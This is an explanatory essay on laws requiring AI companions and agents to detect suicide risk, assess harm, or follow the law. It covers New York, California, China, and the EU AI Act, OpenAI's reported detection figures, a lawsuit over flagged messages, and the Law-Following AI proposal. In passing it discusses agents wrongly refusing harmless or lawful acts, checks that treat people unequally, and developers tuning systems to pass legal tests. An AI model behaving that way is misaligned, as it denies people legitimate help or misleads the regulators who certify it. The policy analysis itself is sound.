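New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It bars operators from offering a companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the system detects one, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 telephone line. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

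California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a similar referral. Operators must also have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made and what protocols they use, and must measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods". A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

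China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went much further than either American law. It would have required providers to recognise extreme emotions and dependence as well as suicidal intent. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a human employee would have had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also have required large services to carry out safety assessments. The final text may differ on these points.

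California's duty covers what the chatbot writes, so an operator could meet it by screening each reply before sending it. New York's covers what the user writes and requires a notice, which the user can ignore and keep chatting. Neither state sets a maximum miss rate or a standard set of test conversations that would serve the purpose of NHTSA's test mannequin. Each operator writes its own protocol, which the authorities or a court may examine after something has gone wrong.

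### How well the detection works

The best figures on how common such conversations are come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the company's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk, and a detector misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would find 1,350 people, miss 150 and raise 9,985 false alarms, so only 12% of the users it flagged would be at risk. A false alarm does little harm if the system only shows the user a telephone number. But if an employee reads the conversation and calls a relative, nearly 10,000 people who were not at risk lose their privacy, and for some of them the relative may be contributing to their distress. The same error rates could therefore be acceptable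 in New York but not under the Chinese draft.

As far as the public record shows, nobody has published real error rates for the systems these laws cover. OpenAI's own tests come closest. On difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an October 2025 update of GPT-5 gave the intended response 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI chose the conversations and defined the intended response, and it has since replaced that model. The figure measures the quality of replies, not how many people at risk the system failed to recognise. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which companion chatbots encourage.

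Detection also achieves little if it triggers no response. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. If that is correct, the check detected the danger but could not act on it. A referral duty would have required at least a notice, but counting referrals would not show whether such notices prevent suicides.

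### Assessing a project or building in a check

Most AI law requires people to assess a system rather than requiring the system to assess its own actions. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and keep the assessment up to date. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that a person can intervene or stop it, but doesn't require the system to estimate harm. These duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because a change that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

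The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, is non-binding guidance. It has four parts: a context analysis, consultation with people the system may affect, an impact assessment, and a plan to reduce the impact. Assessors estimate how probable and how severe each harm is. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be reversed.

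Suppose a city wants an agent to process housing benefit claims. Its staff could complete all four parts of HUDERIA and record that a wrongly stopped payment might leave a family homeless. The agent could still stop payments without estimating the harm of any of them. The staff could also include a rule in their plan that no payment may be stopped until the household has been checked for children, but HUDERIA leaves that choice to them. A duty to assess can therefore produce a harm specification and a reason for a gate without requiring anyone to build the gate.

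EU and California laws on the most capable AI models leave the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. The EU has required developers of these models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against illegal content. These rules cover what a service generates, not the wider effects of an agent's actions.

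The main AI laws of the EU, China, California and New York do not require AI agents in general to estimate the harm of each action and block those above some threshold. Confirming that no such law was in force anywhere by December 2026 would require a search of every jurisdiction. The Asimov Box and hardware that requires a proof of safety are also proposals.

### Agents that must obey the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader duty in *Law-Following AI* (2025). An agent would have to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. The law would require this design in certain settings, especially in government. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the case for the proposal and the criticism of it from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge.

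The proposal replaces the harm specification with existing law. Elected legislatures have approved much of it, its sources are written down, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. No list of moral principles has all these advantages. But a legality check can prevent only the harms that the law forbids. An agent told to cut a company's costs could still close the only factory in a town, because that is legal. It might also refuse a harmless act that breaks an obsolete rule.

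The case for required checks is strongest for AI agents that work for governments. Officials may have immunity or hope for a pardon, so the threat of a lawsuit restrains them less than it does a company. Human officials may still hesitate to carry out an illegal order because they fear prison or have a conscience, but an AI agent built only to do what its superior intends would have neither reason to refuse.

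Some participants thought that ordinary liability would be enough for private companies. A firm that has to pay for harm its AI agent causes, much as it pays for harm its employees cause, has a reason to build in the checks it needs. Others doubted this, because insurers will cover many of the losses. Insurance improves safety only if insurers can price the risk or make customers reduce it, and cybersecurity insurers seem to have done little of either. Few participants disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

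The agent must also be able to tell what is legal, because it would lose most of its usefulness if it had to consult a lawyer before each step. Language models have improved quickly at legal analysis. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. However, an agent has to find the facts that an exam would supply, and the law may differ between jurisdictions. Many offences also depend on intent, and the participants did not agree on what it would mean for an AI system to have intent.

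People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators may have written a rule expecting the authorities to enforce it rarely, and millions of agents that always obeyed it would change its effect. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that perfect obedience is probably not the right goal for many laws. Somebody then has to set a threshold for how much illegality an agent may risk. In an autonomous weapon, a check that is too permissive lets it kill civilians, while one that is too strict may make it refuse a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who rely on it.

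A check could also treat people unequally. If an agent learned from its training data that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman. That could break anti-discrimination law.

O'Keefe and colleagues would make the agent a "legal actor" with duties but no rights. Some participants worried that this would draw attention away from the developers. Others thought the proposal did not go far enough, because fairly finding that an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and a right of appeal. The proceedings concede that agents may need some such rights, though far fewer than a person has.

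A regulator would also have to establish that an agent follows the law well enough to go on sale. Legal test questions can leak into the training data, and a developer can tune a system to the test. Lawyers also often disagree about the right answer, so the regulator would need to decide how to grade the agent before setting a pass mark.
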